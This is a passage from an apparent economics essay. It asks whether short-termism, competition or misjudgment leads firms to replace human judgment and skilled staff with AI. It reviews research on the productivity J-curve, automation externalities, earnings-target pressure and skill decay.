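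*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) explains why a new general-purpose technology, one useful across most of the economy, appears to disappoint at first. Besides installing it, a firm must redesign its processes, train workers and give managers time to gain experience, and the accounts record hardly any of this as investment. If a firm with 100 employees takes ten of them off their usual work for a year to reorganize around AI, it may sell 10% less with the same payroll. Its measured productivity would fall, although it has been building a valuable asset. When sales later rise above their old level, statisticians credit the whole gain to higher productivity and leave out the earlier investment behind it. Measured productivity therefore dips and then climbs, like the letter J. Factories took about a generation to benefit fully from electricity because their owners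 had to rethink the layout of the buildings. The published version of the paper (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) estimates that counting the hidden investment that accompanied computer hardware and software raises US productivity at the end of 2017 to 15.9% above the official level.

That account concerns errors in measured productivity, but profits can follow a similar course because firms usually record retraining and reorganization as expenses immediately, and the disruption itself can be costly. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, studied tens of thousands of US manufacturing businesses using surveys from 2017 and 2021. Plants that used more AI were at first less productive, by 1.3% for a one-standard-deviation difference in use. The loss was about 44% among businesses whose adoption depended on whether the plant had people with AI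 skills, a group that does not represent well-prepared adopters. Profits also fell, stocks of half-finished goods grew and plants shed workers. Later, the early adopters that survived grew faster on average, especially the younger ones.

Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, used a language model to score how deeply each of the largest listed companies used AI, based on its annual reports to regulators from 2016 to 2025. They found a J-shaped pattern in which profit margins dip at the early stages of adoption and are higher among companies that have built AI deeply into their business. This is a correlation, and already successful firms may be more able to adopt AI. Only 11% of the companies had reached the deepest level in 2025, and another 10% were using AI in production.

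The skeptics see a company that pushes through the dip as looking past the next quarter. They can say the same about the boom in AI data centers, in which companies spend cash now in the hope of revenue years later. Slow adoption elsewhere doesn't prove that managers are short-sighted, since a patient firm has good reason to go slowly. Yu and colleagues cite a model by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman in which gradual adoption of a risky technology is best because it gives firms time to learn about the dangers.

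The data center boom is weaker evidence that firms weigh the future well than it looks. Yu and colleagues found that the heavy spending in technology came from fewer than six companies over two years, in a sample of more than 500 firms, and that companies using more AI did not generally spend more on buildings and equipment. The heavy spenders belong to the group whose market power, according to Zoffer, shields them from pressure. Building a data center also uses up cash immediately, but the company spreads the cost over the years it uses the building and the chips, so reported earnings fall much more slowly. A manager worried about her earnings target can therefore approve a data center more easily than a retraining program that costs the same. Finally, enduring a dip shows patience only if the managers expected it.

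More importantly, using AI well and using it to cut staff are separate decisions, and a short horizon affects them differently.

| Decision | Earnings this year | Earnings later | What a short horizon encourages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redesign the work and retrain staff around AI | Lower | Higher if it succeeds | Too little |
| Dismiss staff and give AI their judgment | Higher, once any severance is paid | Lower if the firm still needs what they knew | Too much |
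| Build data centers | Little changed at first | Higher if customers come | Unclear |

A short-sighted firm could buy an AI subscription, dismiss its assessors and skip the year of reorganization that would have made the system safe to rely on. Evidence that firms invest too little in AI therefore does not count against the claim that they replace too many people, since this firm would be doing both.

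Some of what happened in the factories resembles this combination. Among older plants, McElheran and colleagues linked roughly half of the productivity loss to managers abandoning structured practices that had worked well before, and plants using AI were also cutting jobs. But the study did not measure managers' time horizons, and they may have dropped those practices by mistake or because the practices clashed with the new systems. The AI of 2017 to 2021 was also mostly used for prediction in physical production, which is quite different from using a language model to decide insurance claims. A patient firm may also cut jobs when it redesigns its work. It would be evidence of a short horizon if a firm under earnings pressure cut jobs without redesigning its work, while similar firms under less pressure did both.

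## The case that competition or misjudgment is to blame, not short horizons

A company with patient owners and no earnings target could still replace too many people with AI, because its rivals left it little choice or because its managers were wrong about what AI can do. In either case, keeping managers in their jobs longer or paying their bonuses later would not solve the problem.

### Why far-sighted rivals can still automate too much

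*The AI Layoff Trap*, a March 2026 paper by Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas, starts from the fact that workers are also customers. A firm that replaces an employee with AI keeps the whole wage saving, but the employee then has less to spend, which hurts every firm in the industry.

In an industry of seven identical firms, with the values from the paper's illustrations scaled to a wage of $100,000, AI does a worker's job for $30,000, so each replacement saves $70,000. Dismissed workers recover 30% of their income from new jobs or benefits, and workers spend half their income on the industry's products, so each dismissal costs the industry $35,000 in sales. The firms share this loss equally, so the firm that dismisses the worker loses $5,000 in sales and its rivals lose $30,000 combined.

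Some jobs are harder to hand over than others. In the example, the cost of fitting AI into a job rises steadily from nothing for the easiest job to $100,000 for the hardest. A firm keeps replacing people until that cost reaches $65,000, which is the wage saving minus its own share of the lost sales, and so automates 65% of its jobs. If the seven firms decided together, they would count the full $35,000 and stop at 35%. In general:

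share each firm automates = (s − ℓ/N)/k

share that maximizes joint profit = (s − ℓ)/k

Here s is the saving per job, ℓ is the sales the industry loses per job, N is the number of firms, and k is the rate at which the cost of integrating AI rises. The gap between the two shares grows with the number of firms and is zero for a monopolist.

Owners lose from this as well as workers. Suppose each firm has 100 jobs. If every firm automated 35% of them, each firm's profit would rise by $612,500, but if every firm automates 65%, it rises by only $162,500. With a very large number of firms, the gain at 65% disappears. Every firm can foresee this, but automating 65% is still its best choice whatever the others do.

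The conflict is starkest when all jobs are equally easy to automate and the saving is smaller than the lost sales. Suppose ten firms can each save $40,000 per job, each replacement costs the industry $50,000 in sales, split equally among the firms, and integrating AI costs nothing. If all ten replace everyone, each ends up $10,000 per job worse off than before. But a firm that held back alone would lose $45,000 per job, because its rivals' cuts would reduce its sales and it would save no wages. Every firm therefore replaces its whole workforce. This is a prisoner's dilemma like the one in Stein's model, except that it arises between firms.

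The model covers a single period, so it offers no direct comparison of patient and impatient firms. When a game repeats, patient players can sometimes cooperate by threatening to punish anyone who cheats. Falk and Tsoukalas doubt that such threats would work here, because firms cannot observe how much their rivals automate and no punishment can undo an investment a rival has already made.

They test six remedies. The results below are for the seven-firm example, in which firms automate 65% of jobs but would jointly prefer to automate 35%.

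| Remedy | Share automated | Best joint share | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining that raises recovered income from 30% to 65% | 67.5% | 52.5% | Lost sales halve, but rivals still bear most of them |
| Universal basic income | 65% | 35% | It adds the same amount to sales however much firms automate |
| Tax on profits | 65% | 35% | The most profitable choice before tax is also the most profitable after it |
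| Giving workers all the profits | 61% | 35% | Workers spend only half of this money in the industry |
| Agreement among six of the seven firms | 40% (65% at the seventh) | 35% | Members ignore the seventh firm's losses, and each gains by breaking the agreement |
| Tax of $30,000 per automated job | 35% | 35% | Each firm pays for the sales its rivals lose |

Only the tax on automation closes the gap, because it alone charges a firm for the harm that each replacement does to its rivals. The government could spend the revenue on retraining, which would reduce the problem and therefore the tax needed. However, the comparison leaves out administrative costs, and Falk and Tsoukalas warn that a country acting alone might drive automation abroad.

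Better AI does not help either. If AI also produces more per job than a person, each firm automates further to take customers from the others. Since they all do this, none gains market share, and the gap widens.

How much this matters for a real firm depends heavily on where its workers spend their money. Insurance assessors, for example, spend little of their pay on insurance. If workers spent 5% of their income in the industry instead of 50%, the gap in the seven-firm example would shrink from 30 percentage points to 3. The rest of the lost spending would hurt other industries, and the paper argues that counting those would make the total harm larger. But most of the harm would then not fall on the owners of the firms making the cuts.

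The model also assumes that AI does each job as well as the person did. It can explain why firms might dismiss too many people, but it does not account for lost knowledge or bad decisions. Its most distinctive prediction is that profits fall while mass layoffs continue, whereas a technology that cuts costs would normally raise profits. Falk and Tsoukalas say that displacement has not yet been large or fast enough to cause this, and they describe their result as a "structural vulnerability", not a crisis already under way.

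### Who pays for skill that workers can take with them

Firms also compete for workers, which can discourage even a patient employer from preserving skill. Gary Becker argued in 1962 that a firm in a competitive labor market will not pay for general training, meaning training that is equally useful to other employers. Once trained, a worker can leave for any firm that will pay what she is now worth, so her employer has to match that wage and cannot recover the cost of training her. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) quotes Becker's conclusion that the costs and returns would be "borne by trainees, not by firms". It also cites a 1999 reply by Daron Acemoglu and Jörn-Steffen Pischke, who showed that firms may pay for general training if wages rise more slowly than skill, since the firm then keeps part of the benefit.

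An insurer that lets a junior assess claims the AI could handle accepts slower work to train her. If she can take the skill to a rival, owners may refuse to fund the training however far ahead they look. Becker's argument can therefore explain why firms neglect general skills, but it hardly explains why they would neglect knowledge that is useful only inside the firm, such as why it wrote an old policy the way it did. No rival will pay her more for that knowledge, so the firm can expect to keep much of the benefit.

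Singh and colleagues model a firm whose AI is better than its workers but sometimes fails. In each of two periods, the firm chooses how much of the work a worker takes part in. Involving her lowers output while the AI works, but keeps her skilled enough to take over when it fails. More reliable AI makes her skill harder to maintain because she gets less practice at working alone. With the learning and forgetting rates from one of the paper's illustrations, she must take part in 57% of the work to keep her skill if the AI fails 45% of the time, and 86% if it fails only 10% of the time.

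The first of the paper's three findings is that when workers can change jobs, the people a firm keeps involved can shift from its weakest staff to its strongest. If workers cannot move, the firm concentrates on the least skilled, who have the most to learn and whom it can bring up to a useful level at the lowest cost. If they can move, they prefer employers that build their skill, and firms use interesting work to attract them. This favors workers just below the AI's level, because involving them reduces output only slightly and extra skill raises their future pay the most.

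The second finding is that AI's capability and reliability affect workers' involvement differently. If workers cannot leave, greater reliability reduces their involvement, but greater future capability has no effect because the firm will need them only when the AI fails. If they can leave, greater capability increases their involvement because they learn more from working with a better system, while greater reliability can increase or reduce it.

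Third, mobility reduces investment in skill, as Becker predicted, when workers pay little attention to how much a job will teach them. When they pay more attention, a firm may involve them later than it otherwise would, and two identical firms can behave differently. In one example, one firm builds skill, while the other builds none, hires from the same pool of workers afterwards, and earns about 3.6% more. Both firms are equally patient, so a short horizon can't explain the second firm's choice.

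Horizons still matter in this model. In the last period, a firm whose workers cannot leave gives the AI everything it can do better than they can, because there is no future to prepare for. A manager about to leave her job would do the same. The discount rate also matters. By the paper's formula, raising the rate between the two periods from about 5% to 33% lowers the skill the firm wants its workers to have from about half of the AI's level to less than a third. The model assumes that employing the worker is always profitable, so it covers how much work she keeps, not whether the firm dismisses her.

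### Competitive pressure to give up oversight

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extends the argument from jobs to authority. As AI gets better and faster at choosing investments and suppliers, a company that insists on strict human oversight may fall behind rivals that don't. Employers also have a legal incentive to use AI, because they must pay payroll taxes and meet safety standards for people but face few equivalent costs for AI. Companies may also stop training people for work they expect AI to take over, which Kulveit and colleagues call "anticipatory disinvestment". If an assessor takes five years to train and the insurer expects AI to take over the job within three, even a patient owner might not train one. Once many firms reason this way, they have few skilled people left and need the AI even if it is worse than they expected.

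Oversight can also become more expensive as AI improves. Singh and colleagues describe a model by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon in which a more reliable AI makes it prohibitively costly to keep people vigilant, so a firm may prefer a less reliable one.

These arguments depend on AI continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, says they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. The arguments also depend on oversight costing a firm more than it saves. In the earlier example, from year 4 onward, replacing the assessors cost the insurer more than it saved. A rival that kept its assessors would have the advantage from then on, if it survived three years of competing against the insurer's lower prices.

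If a competitor replaces human judgment with AI and charges a slightly lower premium, whether an insurer that keeps human judgment survives depends on the patience of its customers and lenders. If customers switch and lenders will not cover three years of losses, even owners who look far ahead may have to copy the competitor. With enough cash, they could wait and win the customers back. Competition can therefore force a patient firm into a harmful replacement, but in a case like this it does so partly because customers or lenders have short horizons.

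### Why executives might overrate AI

Executives may instead replace people because they overestimate AI. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) offers the best-reasoned account of how this could happen. AI is "jagged" in that it can do one task well and fail at another that looks just as easy. Managers see a strong average score on a standard test and order their staff to use the tool. But of two systems with the same score, the more uneven one is less reliable in daily use. Staff who want to save effort then hand over borderline cases where the AI does more harm than good, which lowers the quality of the work. People lose trust in the tool and keep to the few uses they consider safe, but a firm that has already dismissed the people who did the work cannot retreat in this way.

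In an experiment with an earlier generation of AI, *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people overestimated AI's performance relative to their own. They also expected an AI that was good at one thing to be good at others, even after seeing evidence against it. An executive who has watched a model draft an excellent letter might be misled into assuming it can also judge a disputed claim. Experience does not always correct such beliefs. Software developers in METR's trial expected AI to make them 24% faster, and after it slowed them down they still thought it had made them about 20% faster, according to *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026).

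People may also underestimate how much they rely on AI. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people said they would use AI for 33% of a set of tasks, but participants used it for 47%. Executives who ask staff how much they still use their own judgment may therefore get an overestimate.

Peter Cappelli, a management professor at Wharton, puts much of the blame on salesmanship. He writes in Fortune (2026) that developers imagine uses for a new tool and vendors then push those uses hard, without considering what they would cost or what else a company would have to change. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes employers who encourage workers to overrate AI by judging them on how much they use it. In the paper's model, workers who overrate AI put in less effort than the firm wants. Executives may also overlook how the remaining staff will react to layoffs. Mark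 Ma, writing about his own research in another Fortune (2026) article, argues that AI layoffs turn employees against the technology and so cancel the productivity gains that managers expected.

Such mistakes can last because firms get poor feedback. An insurer hears from customers who appeal a refused claim, but rarely from those who give up. Singh and colleagues cite work by Francis de Véricourt and Huseyin Gürkan showing that people who supervise an AI may never learn whether it is better than they are, because the decisions they check are a biased sample.

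Surveys confirm that executives' expectations run ahead of results. McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* (2026) reports that 32% of respondents in 2025 expected AI to reduce their organization's headcount over the next year. A year later, only 14% reported a reduction, yet 39% expected one in the following year. The gap shows poor forecasting but not excessive replacement, since a firm that expected to cut jobs and then kept them has not replaced anyone.

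Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed 734 financial executives, mostly in late 2025. On average, executives said AI had raised output per worker that year by 2.1% at large firms and 1.7% at small ones. But the effects they reported on revenue and employment implied a gain of about 0.6%. Baslandze and colleagues think the difference probably reflects a delay before better work brings in more revenue, and note that the gains executives reported for 2025 are close to those implied by the same executives' forecasts for 2026. This is weak evidence of a delay, because both numbers would be too high if the executives were too optimistic about AI in general.

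Low profits after adopting AI are ambiguous for the same reason. Yu and colleagues found an early dip in profitability of 1% to 3% and an advantage of about 6% for the deepest adopters, both compared with companies without AI. The dip could reflect a mistake or a sound investment that has yet to pay off. Weak productivity doesn't prove an error either. Daron Acemoglu worries about "so-so automation", which Bloomberg's *How ‘Meh’ AI Could Cost Companies More Than It Saves* (2025) describes as technology that lets companies cut jobs without becoming much more productive. If an AI system does a $100,000 job equally well for $95,000, the owners gain $5,000 by replacing the worker, even though she loses far more.

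Misjudgment could spread if firms copy each other. A bank that sees five rivals cut staff may conclude that they know something about AI that it doesn't, when four of them were only following the first. But firms can also copy each other without being wrong about AI. Al Habtoor Research Centre's *Fired by AI Rehired by Reality* (2026) argues that many firms cut too far at the same time because investors rewarded visible job cuts, which were an easy way to signal that a company was modern and disciplined. A manager who cuts staff for that reason may understand AI perfectly well. She is acting like Stein's managers, so the short-horizon explanation fits her decision better than misjudgment does.

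### Telling the explanations apart

A firm that dismisses people and soon has to rehire them has probably made a mistake. A manager who knowingly gave up later profits for a better quarter would have expected the losses, so they would give her no reason to change her mind. Klarna's return to human customer service therefore suggests misjudgment, since the same chief executive who oversaw the cuts later admitted going too far.

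A reversal is weaker evidence of error if the manager has changed, because a successor may be undoing a sacrifice that her predecessor made on purpose. A reversal can also follow a sensible gamble that failed. In the insurer example, replacing the assessors could be right even if better AI would probably arrive too late. A short horizon can also cause errors, because it gives a manager less reason to investigate what will happen after she leaves. A firm may also never reverse its decision because it has nobody left to rehire.

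If competition is to blame, a firm might regret its job cuts and still not reverse them, because being the only one to rehire would raise its costs without recovering the sales it lost through its rivals' cuts. The four explanations therefore lead to different expectations, though more than one can apply to the same firm.

| Explanation | Which firms replace most | What happens afterwards | What would help |
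|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizons | Those whose managers will leave soon or are about to miss an earnings target | Profits rise, then fall, and the manager who made the cuts does not reverse them | Pay that depends on later results, or owners who insist on a longer view |
| Sound business reasons | Those where AI is cheapest compared with staff, counting its risks | Profits rise and stay higher | Owners need no remedy, though workers may |
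| Competition | Those with many rivals and very capable AI | Profits fall across the industry, but no firm reverses alone | A tax on automation |
| Misjudgment | Those that know least about AI's limits or their own staff's work | Errors surprise the managers, who rehire if they can | Trials and better information before any dismissals |

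## Do managers give up long-run value to meet earnings targets?

If short horizons lead firms to replace too many people, a firm about to miss an earnings target should make cuts that a similar firm in no danger of missing its target does not. Economists have looked for such cuts in research budgets, machinery and jobs, and have asked executives whether they would make them.

### What finance executives say they would do

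In *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) report on a survey of finance executives at 401 companies in late 2003, along with 20 interviews. The survey asked what steps, within accounting rules, their company might take if it looked likely to miss its earnings target near the end of the quarter. Of about 300 respondents from public companies, 80% agreed that their company might cut discretionary spending such as research, advertising and maintenance, and 55% agreed that it might delay a new project "even if this entails a small sacrifice in value". Only 8% said that it might change accounting assumptions, such as those behind pension costs.

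Respondents commit to little when they agree that a company "might" do something, so another question gave them a specific case. A company pays 12% a year for its capital, and late in the quarter it finds a project that returns 16% at the same risk. Analysts expect earnings of $1.90 per share, and the project would lower this quarter's earnings by ten cents per share.

| Earnings per share without the project | Earnings per share with it | Average probability of going ahead |
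|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $1.90 | 80% |
| $1.90 | $1.80 | 59% |
| $1.80 | $1.70 | 55% |
| $1.40 | $1.30 | 52% |

The project is equally good in every row, so the drop from 80% to 59% reflects the target. The share of executives who were certain their company would go ahead fell from 45% to 18%. Executives were even less willing to accept the project in the last row, which surprised Graham and his co-authors because a company already set to miss by 50 cents cannot meet its target by refusing the project. Executives seem to resist any further loss of profit in a bad quarter, even when it does not affect whether they meet the target.

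In the survey's most quoted result, 78% of respondents said their company would give up some value to avoid a bumpy path of earnings. Fifty-two percent would accept a small sacrifice, 24% a moderate one and 2% a large one.

Executives cited credibility with investors (86%) and management's reputation (77%) far more often than bonuses (40%) as reasons for meeting earnings targets. Several explained that investors expect any well-run company to be able to find an extra cent or two of earnings, so they take a small miss as a sign of hidden trouble. Most thought they were right to sacrifice some value, given how harshly investors would punish a miss. They were describing much the same trap as in Stein's model.

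Only about 10% of the executives approached took part, and their answers about a hypothetical quarter may not match what they actually do. The survey also followed the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, which may have made executives more willing to admit to cutting spending than to adjusting the books. But few people like to admit to destroying value, so Graham and colleagues suggest the true figures could be higher.

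Of the 46 private companies that answered, about 59% said they might delay a valuable project to meet a target, slightly more than among public companies, although analysts rarely forecast a private company's earnings. One finance chief at a private firm said steady earnings keep the bank from getting nervous. Some of the pressure for short-run results evidently comes from lenders, and a firm would not escape it by going private.

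### What firms do near the target

Terry looked for the same behavior in the records of about 1,500 US companies from 1990 to 2018. He used a regression discontinuity, which compares cases just above and just below a threshold, in this case analysts' profit forecasts.

| Outcome | Firms that just met the forecast, compared with those that just missed |
|---|---|
| Growth in research spending | 4.4 percentage points lower |
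| Growth in selling and administrative spending | 3.5 percentage points lower |
| Growth in spending on plant and equipment | No clear difference |
| Growth in new patents over the next four years | 23% lower |
| Pay of the chief executive and finance chief | 3.6% higher |
| Chance that such an executive leaves within a year | 3.6 percentage points lower (average 12.3%) |

Firms cut where doing so most helps reported profit. Research and administrative spending reduces profit immediately, whereas firms spread the cost of a machine or data center over several years. Much of what they cut pays for people. In 2008, about 60% of US companies' domestic research spending went to staff.

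A regression discontinuity usually measures the effect of crossing a threshold, because the people or firms near it cannot choose their side. Firms close to an earnings forecast can often choose theirs. In Terry's data from 2003 onward, firms were almost 1.8 times as likely to just meet a forecast as to just miss it, which chance would not produce. He therefore treats the differences between these groups as a sign that some firms met their targets by cutting spending, not as effects of meeting a target. The size of the gap also does not measure the total damage. In Terry's model, managers who are less sure of their final profit cut research more evenly as a precaution, so the gap at the threshold shrinks while the harm to growth increases.

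Almeida, Fos and Kronlund (2015), in *The Real Effects of Share Repurchases*, come closer to isolating cause and effect. They study buybacks, in which a company buys its own shares and so divides its profit among fewer of them. In their example, a company with a billion shares is about to report earnings of $2.99 per share when analysts expect $3.00. It spends $600 million, about 1% of its market value, to buy ten million shares at $60 each. It loses about $5 million in interest on that cash, but its earnings per share rise to $3.01.

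Almeida, Fos and Kronlund calculated what each firm's earnings per share would have been without buybacks. Firms on course to miss the earnings forecast by a cent or so should otherwise resemble firms on course to just meet it, but they were more than twice as likely to make a buyback that raised earnings per share by at least a cent (about 3.5%, compared with under 1.5%). Over the next four quarters, buybacks prompted by this pressure were associated with cuts equal to about 10% of average capital spending, 5% of average employment and 3% of average research spending. The pattern was weak or absent among firms that did not mention earnings per share in their annual proxy statements. Those firms presumably cared less about the target, which supports the view that the target caused the cuts.

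Shareholders did not lose on average. The firms' later return on assets was similar to that of firms that had met the forecast without buybacks, and investors reacted as favorably to their results. Among firms that cut jobs or investment in the same quarter, the share price reaction was 0.23% weaker than among those that did not, and later performance was worse. But these firms had chosen to pay for buybacks through cuts, and may already have been in worse shape. Earnings pressure therefore led firms to cut jobs, but this study cannot rule out that those jobs were worth little to shareholders.

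### Whether the cuts do lasting harm

Almeida, Fos and Kronlund worked on two later projects that used the same threshold to study how the cuts affected the firms, with opposite results.

Almeida, Ersahin and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Short-Term Incentives Affect Long-Term Productivity?*, linked public manufacturers to confidential census records of their plants from 1988 to 2013. Firms on course to narrowly miss an earnings forecast became about 1.3% less productive over the next three years than firms on course to just meet it. Productivity is output relative to all the labor, equipment and materials used. If a firm with revenue of $125 million and costs of $100 million lost 1.3% of its revenue while its costs stayed the same, its profit would fall by 6.5%.

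The firms cut spending on new machinery and information technology, which plants need to stay productive. They made cuts at good and bad plants alike, whereas they normally put less money and fewer new workers into weaker plants. This is some evidence against the view that earnings pressure removes mostly waste, and against Kaplan's objection that short-termism has left no mark on profits. The harm was greater where firms reduced their total number of employees than where they only slowed hiring. The final version, Almeida, Ersahin and colleagues (2026), again attributes the loss to weaker investment in technology and poor allocation between plants.

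The loss was also concentrated among firms that explicitly tied the chief executive's pay to earnings per share, and it was smaller at firms whose large investors tended to hold shares for a long time. Both results fit the short-horizon explanation better than simple misjudgment, which should not depend on how the firm pays its chief executive. But the loss was also concentrated among firms short of funds and firms with more plants in heavily unionized states, where Almeida and colleagues think labor rules made it harder to target the cuts. The damage therefore depended on obstacles to sensible cuts as well as on the manager's motive. One of the researchers thinks the results apply to all industries (quoted in Warren, 2026, *The Cost of Being Short Term*), but the census records cover only manufacturing.

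Almeida, Fos and colleagues found contrary evidence in *Innovation under Pressure*, a study of 2,312 firms that had recently filed patents. Over the four quarters after a near miss, firms under pressure spent less on research but produced more patents. Later inventors cited these patents more often, and the stock market valued them more highly. Only firms with a poor record of turning research money into patents cut their research budgets. Firms with a good record maintained their budgets, moved into technologies that were new to them and accounted for all of the improvement. The gains were concentrated in industries where products change quickly and firms can easily redirect their research.

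The patent study appears to contradict Terry, who found fewer patents among firms that just met their forecasts, but the two sort firms differently. Terry's group includes firms that met the target by cutting research. The patent study compares firms by what they would have earned without buybacks, and finds no jump in research cuts at the threshold in the same quarter. Managers in that study were under pressure because their firms had spent cash on shares, and they had some months to decide what to give up. A manager with two weeks left in the quarter probably cuts whatever she can stop fastest, while one with a year to save the same amount can compare projects first.

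Even with three years to adjust, the manufacturers spread their cuts badly. The researchers suggest that research departments are easier to reorganize than factories. Patents also leave a public record of who has produced something useful. An insurer has no comparable record of which claims assessors prevent expensive mistakes, so it would have trouble copying the firms that used pressure well.

### Comparing short and long horizons directly

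Near misses can show how pressure affects managers, but not whether a manager with a longer horizon would have resisted it. *Equity Vesting and Investment* (Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, 2016) uses the timing of chief executives' pay to study changes in horizon within the same firm. Companies often pay chief executives in shares and options that they cannot sell or use for several years. When this equity vests, or becomes available to sell, depends mostly on decisions the board made long before. A chief executive with a lot of equity vesting this quarter has more reason to care about the current share price than she did three months earlier.

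When one standard deviation more equity vested in a quarter, a typical amount of variation, chief executives sold about $140,000 more of their shares that quarter. Their firms' growth in research and capital spending was lower by an annualized 0.2% of assets, or 11% of average investment. The firms were also more likely to issue optimistic earnings guidance, and chief executives tended to sell just after it came out.

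Edmans and colleagues consider two explanations other than short-termism for why firms invested less when their chief executives' equity vested. Boards might have scheduled the vesting for quarters in which they expected few good projects, but the result held for equity granted at least two years earlier, when such quarters would have been hard to predict. Or chief executives who usually invest too much might have become more disciplined, but then other costs should have fallen too, and they did not. The effect was generally weaker for younger chief executives, who have longer careers to protect, and in firms with more large shareholders. These tests are indirect, because the researchers could observe how much a firm invested but not whether the projects it dropped were good.

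A follow-up, *The long term consequences of short term incentives* (Edmans 2019), gives some evidence on value. It links vesting equity to more buybacks and acquisitions, and finds that the acquisitions are followed by poor long-run returns. Chief executives also sold their own shares shortly after the buybacks, which they would be unlikely to do if they thought the stock was undervalued.

Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist (2014), in *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing*, compare listed companies with similar private ones, on the assumption that private owners face less short-term pressure. The data cover about 300,000 yearly observations of firms from 2001 to 2011, according to Asker and Ljungqvist's summary, *Public Companies Exhibit Investment Myopia*. They find that listed firms invest substantially less and respond less when investment opportunities improve, especially in industries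 where share prices react strongly to earnings news. Earnings pressure would produce this industry pattern, but firms choose whether to list, and matching them on visible characteristics cannot remove every other difference. The gap might also arise because private owners who enjoy expanding their companies invest too much.

According to the same summary, 86% of US firms with more than 500 employees are private. Quarterly targets could therefore explain excessive replacement of human judgment with AI at only a minority of large employers, unless private firms feel similar pressure from their banks, as some did in the 2003 survey.

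### How owners can gain while the economy loses

Terry estimates that short-term pressure raises a firm's value by about 1%, despite the research cuts he documents. In his model, managers want more research than owners do because it brings prestige and enlarges the business they run, and short-term pressure limits this excess.

Suppose a research project costs $10 million and will bring the owners $9 million in today's money. It will bring other people $3 million, because rivals will build on the discovery and customers will pay less for the product than it is worth to them. The manager wants to go ahead anyway, but drops the project to meet her earnings target. Dropping it leaves the owners $1 million better off and society as a whole $2 million worse off.

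If the project would bring the owners $11 million instead, and she drops it only because it falls in a bad quarter, the owners lose $1 million and society loses $4 million. Only this cancellation is short-termism by the owners' valuation, because the earlier one benefits the owners while imposing an externality on everyone else.

In Terry's model, pressure to meet earnings targets causes some cancellations that benefit owners and others that hurt them, and the benefits are larger. Without the pressure, the average firm would be worth about 1.25% less. But society loses from both kinds of cancellation, so the economy would grow about 0.05 percentage points faster each year without the pressure, and output would be about 0.25% higher after five years. The gain in welfare would be equivalent to a rise in consumption of about 1.1%. When Terry repeated the exercise under a dozen other assumptions,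 owners' gain from the pressure ranged from 0.4% to 1.7%, and the loss of welfare ranged from 0.4% to 1.5%.

The gain to owners from earnings targets depends on managers wanting to spend too much on research. Terry infers the strength of this preference from how tightly firms cluster just above their targets and how their research spending moves with profits, rather than observing it directly. If managers had no such bias, the targets would only cause harmful cancellations of research.

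When a firm cuts training or staff, how much of the loss falls on its owners depends on whether other employers could use what the staff know. Cuts in general training also harm rivals that would later have hired some of the trainees, whereas the owners bear most of the loss of institutional knowledge. Terry's result that earnings pressure helps owners at society's expense therefore applies better to cuts in general training than to the loss of institutional knowledge.

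### What carries over to AI

None of these studies measures the use of AI, and their data predate language models that could do much office work. The studies by Almeida and his co-authors also leave out banks and insurers, where people exercise much of the judgment that AI might replace. They do show that managers under pressure give up things whose loss will appear later and favor cuts that raise reported profit at once.

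Until recently, managers trying to meet an earnings target had reason to keep many experienced employees, because customers would soon notice if they left. An insurer that dismissed its claims assessors to meet a quarterly target would have had a backlog of unpaid claims by the end of the quarter. Research and maintenance were safer to cut because current customers would not notice. If AI can process claims well enough for a while, current customers may not notice the loss of assessors either, which makes dismissing them similar to cutting research.

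However, replacing staff with AI can lower earnings at first. The invented insurer would save ten cents per share a year in wages, or 2.5 cents a quarter. That would cover the near misses in these studies, which are often a cent or two. But if the insurer gives the assessors six months' pay as severance, it spends five cents per share up front, and the current quarter's earnings fall. A manager planning for next year's targets might accept that, but one trying to meet this quarter's target would do better to freeze hiring and let AI cover the empty posts. The finance chiefs interviewed in 2003 mentioned postponing or eliminating hiring. Among the manufacturers, slower hiring did less damage than reducing the workforce, but it could still leave a firm short of trained people years later.

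Pressure to meet earnings targets can also slow the adoption of AI. The same finance chiefs mentioned delaying or canceling software purchases, and the manufacturers cut spending on information technology as well as machinery. A firm that must buy a costly new system before it can replace staff may therefore keep them longer when earnings are tight. Firms that already pay for the tools don't have this reason to wait.

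Vesting dates offer a practical way to test whether short-term pressure leads firms to replace human judgment with AI. Caosun and Aral proposed assigning bonuses at random, but few companies would agree to that. Boards already create something similar when they set, years ahead, the quarters in which a chief executive can sell shares. Researchers could check whether firms hand more judgment to AI in those quarters than in the ones around them. If they do, cheaper AI or stronger competition could not easily explain the timing.

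## How fast skill and institutional knowledge decay once AI does the work

Short-termism can lead firms to replace too much human judgment with AI only if the losses come late. If an insurer dismissed its claims assessors and its decisions went wrong a month later, the manager responsible would still be there to take the blame. Even patient owners would give little weight to losses that took thirty years to appear. The argument therefore depends on how quickly people lose skill when AI does their work, how quickly a firm loses institutional knowledge, and how long it takes for a gap in junior hiring to cause a shortage of experts.

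### Experienced staff who stay in their jobs

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centers that introduced AI to mark suspicious growths on the screen. The centers then used the AI on some dates and not on others. The main comparison covers only examinations done without AI, 795 from the three months before AI was introduced and 648 from the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after.

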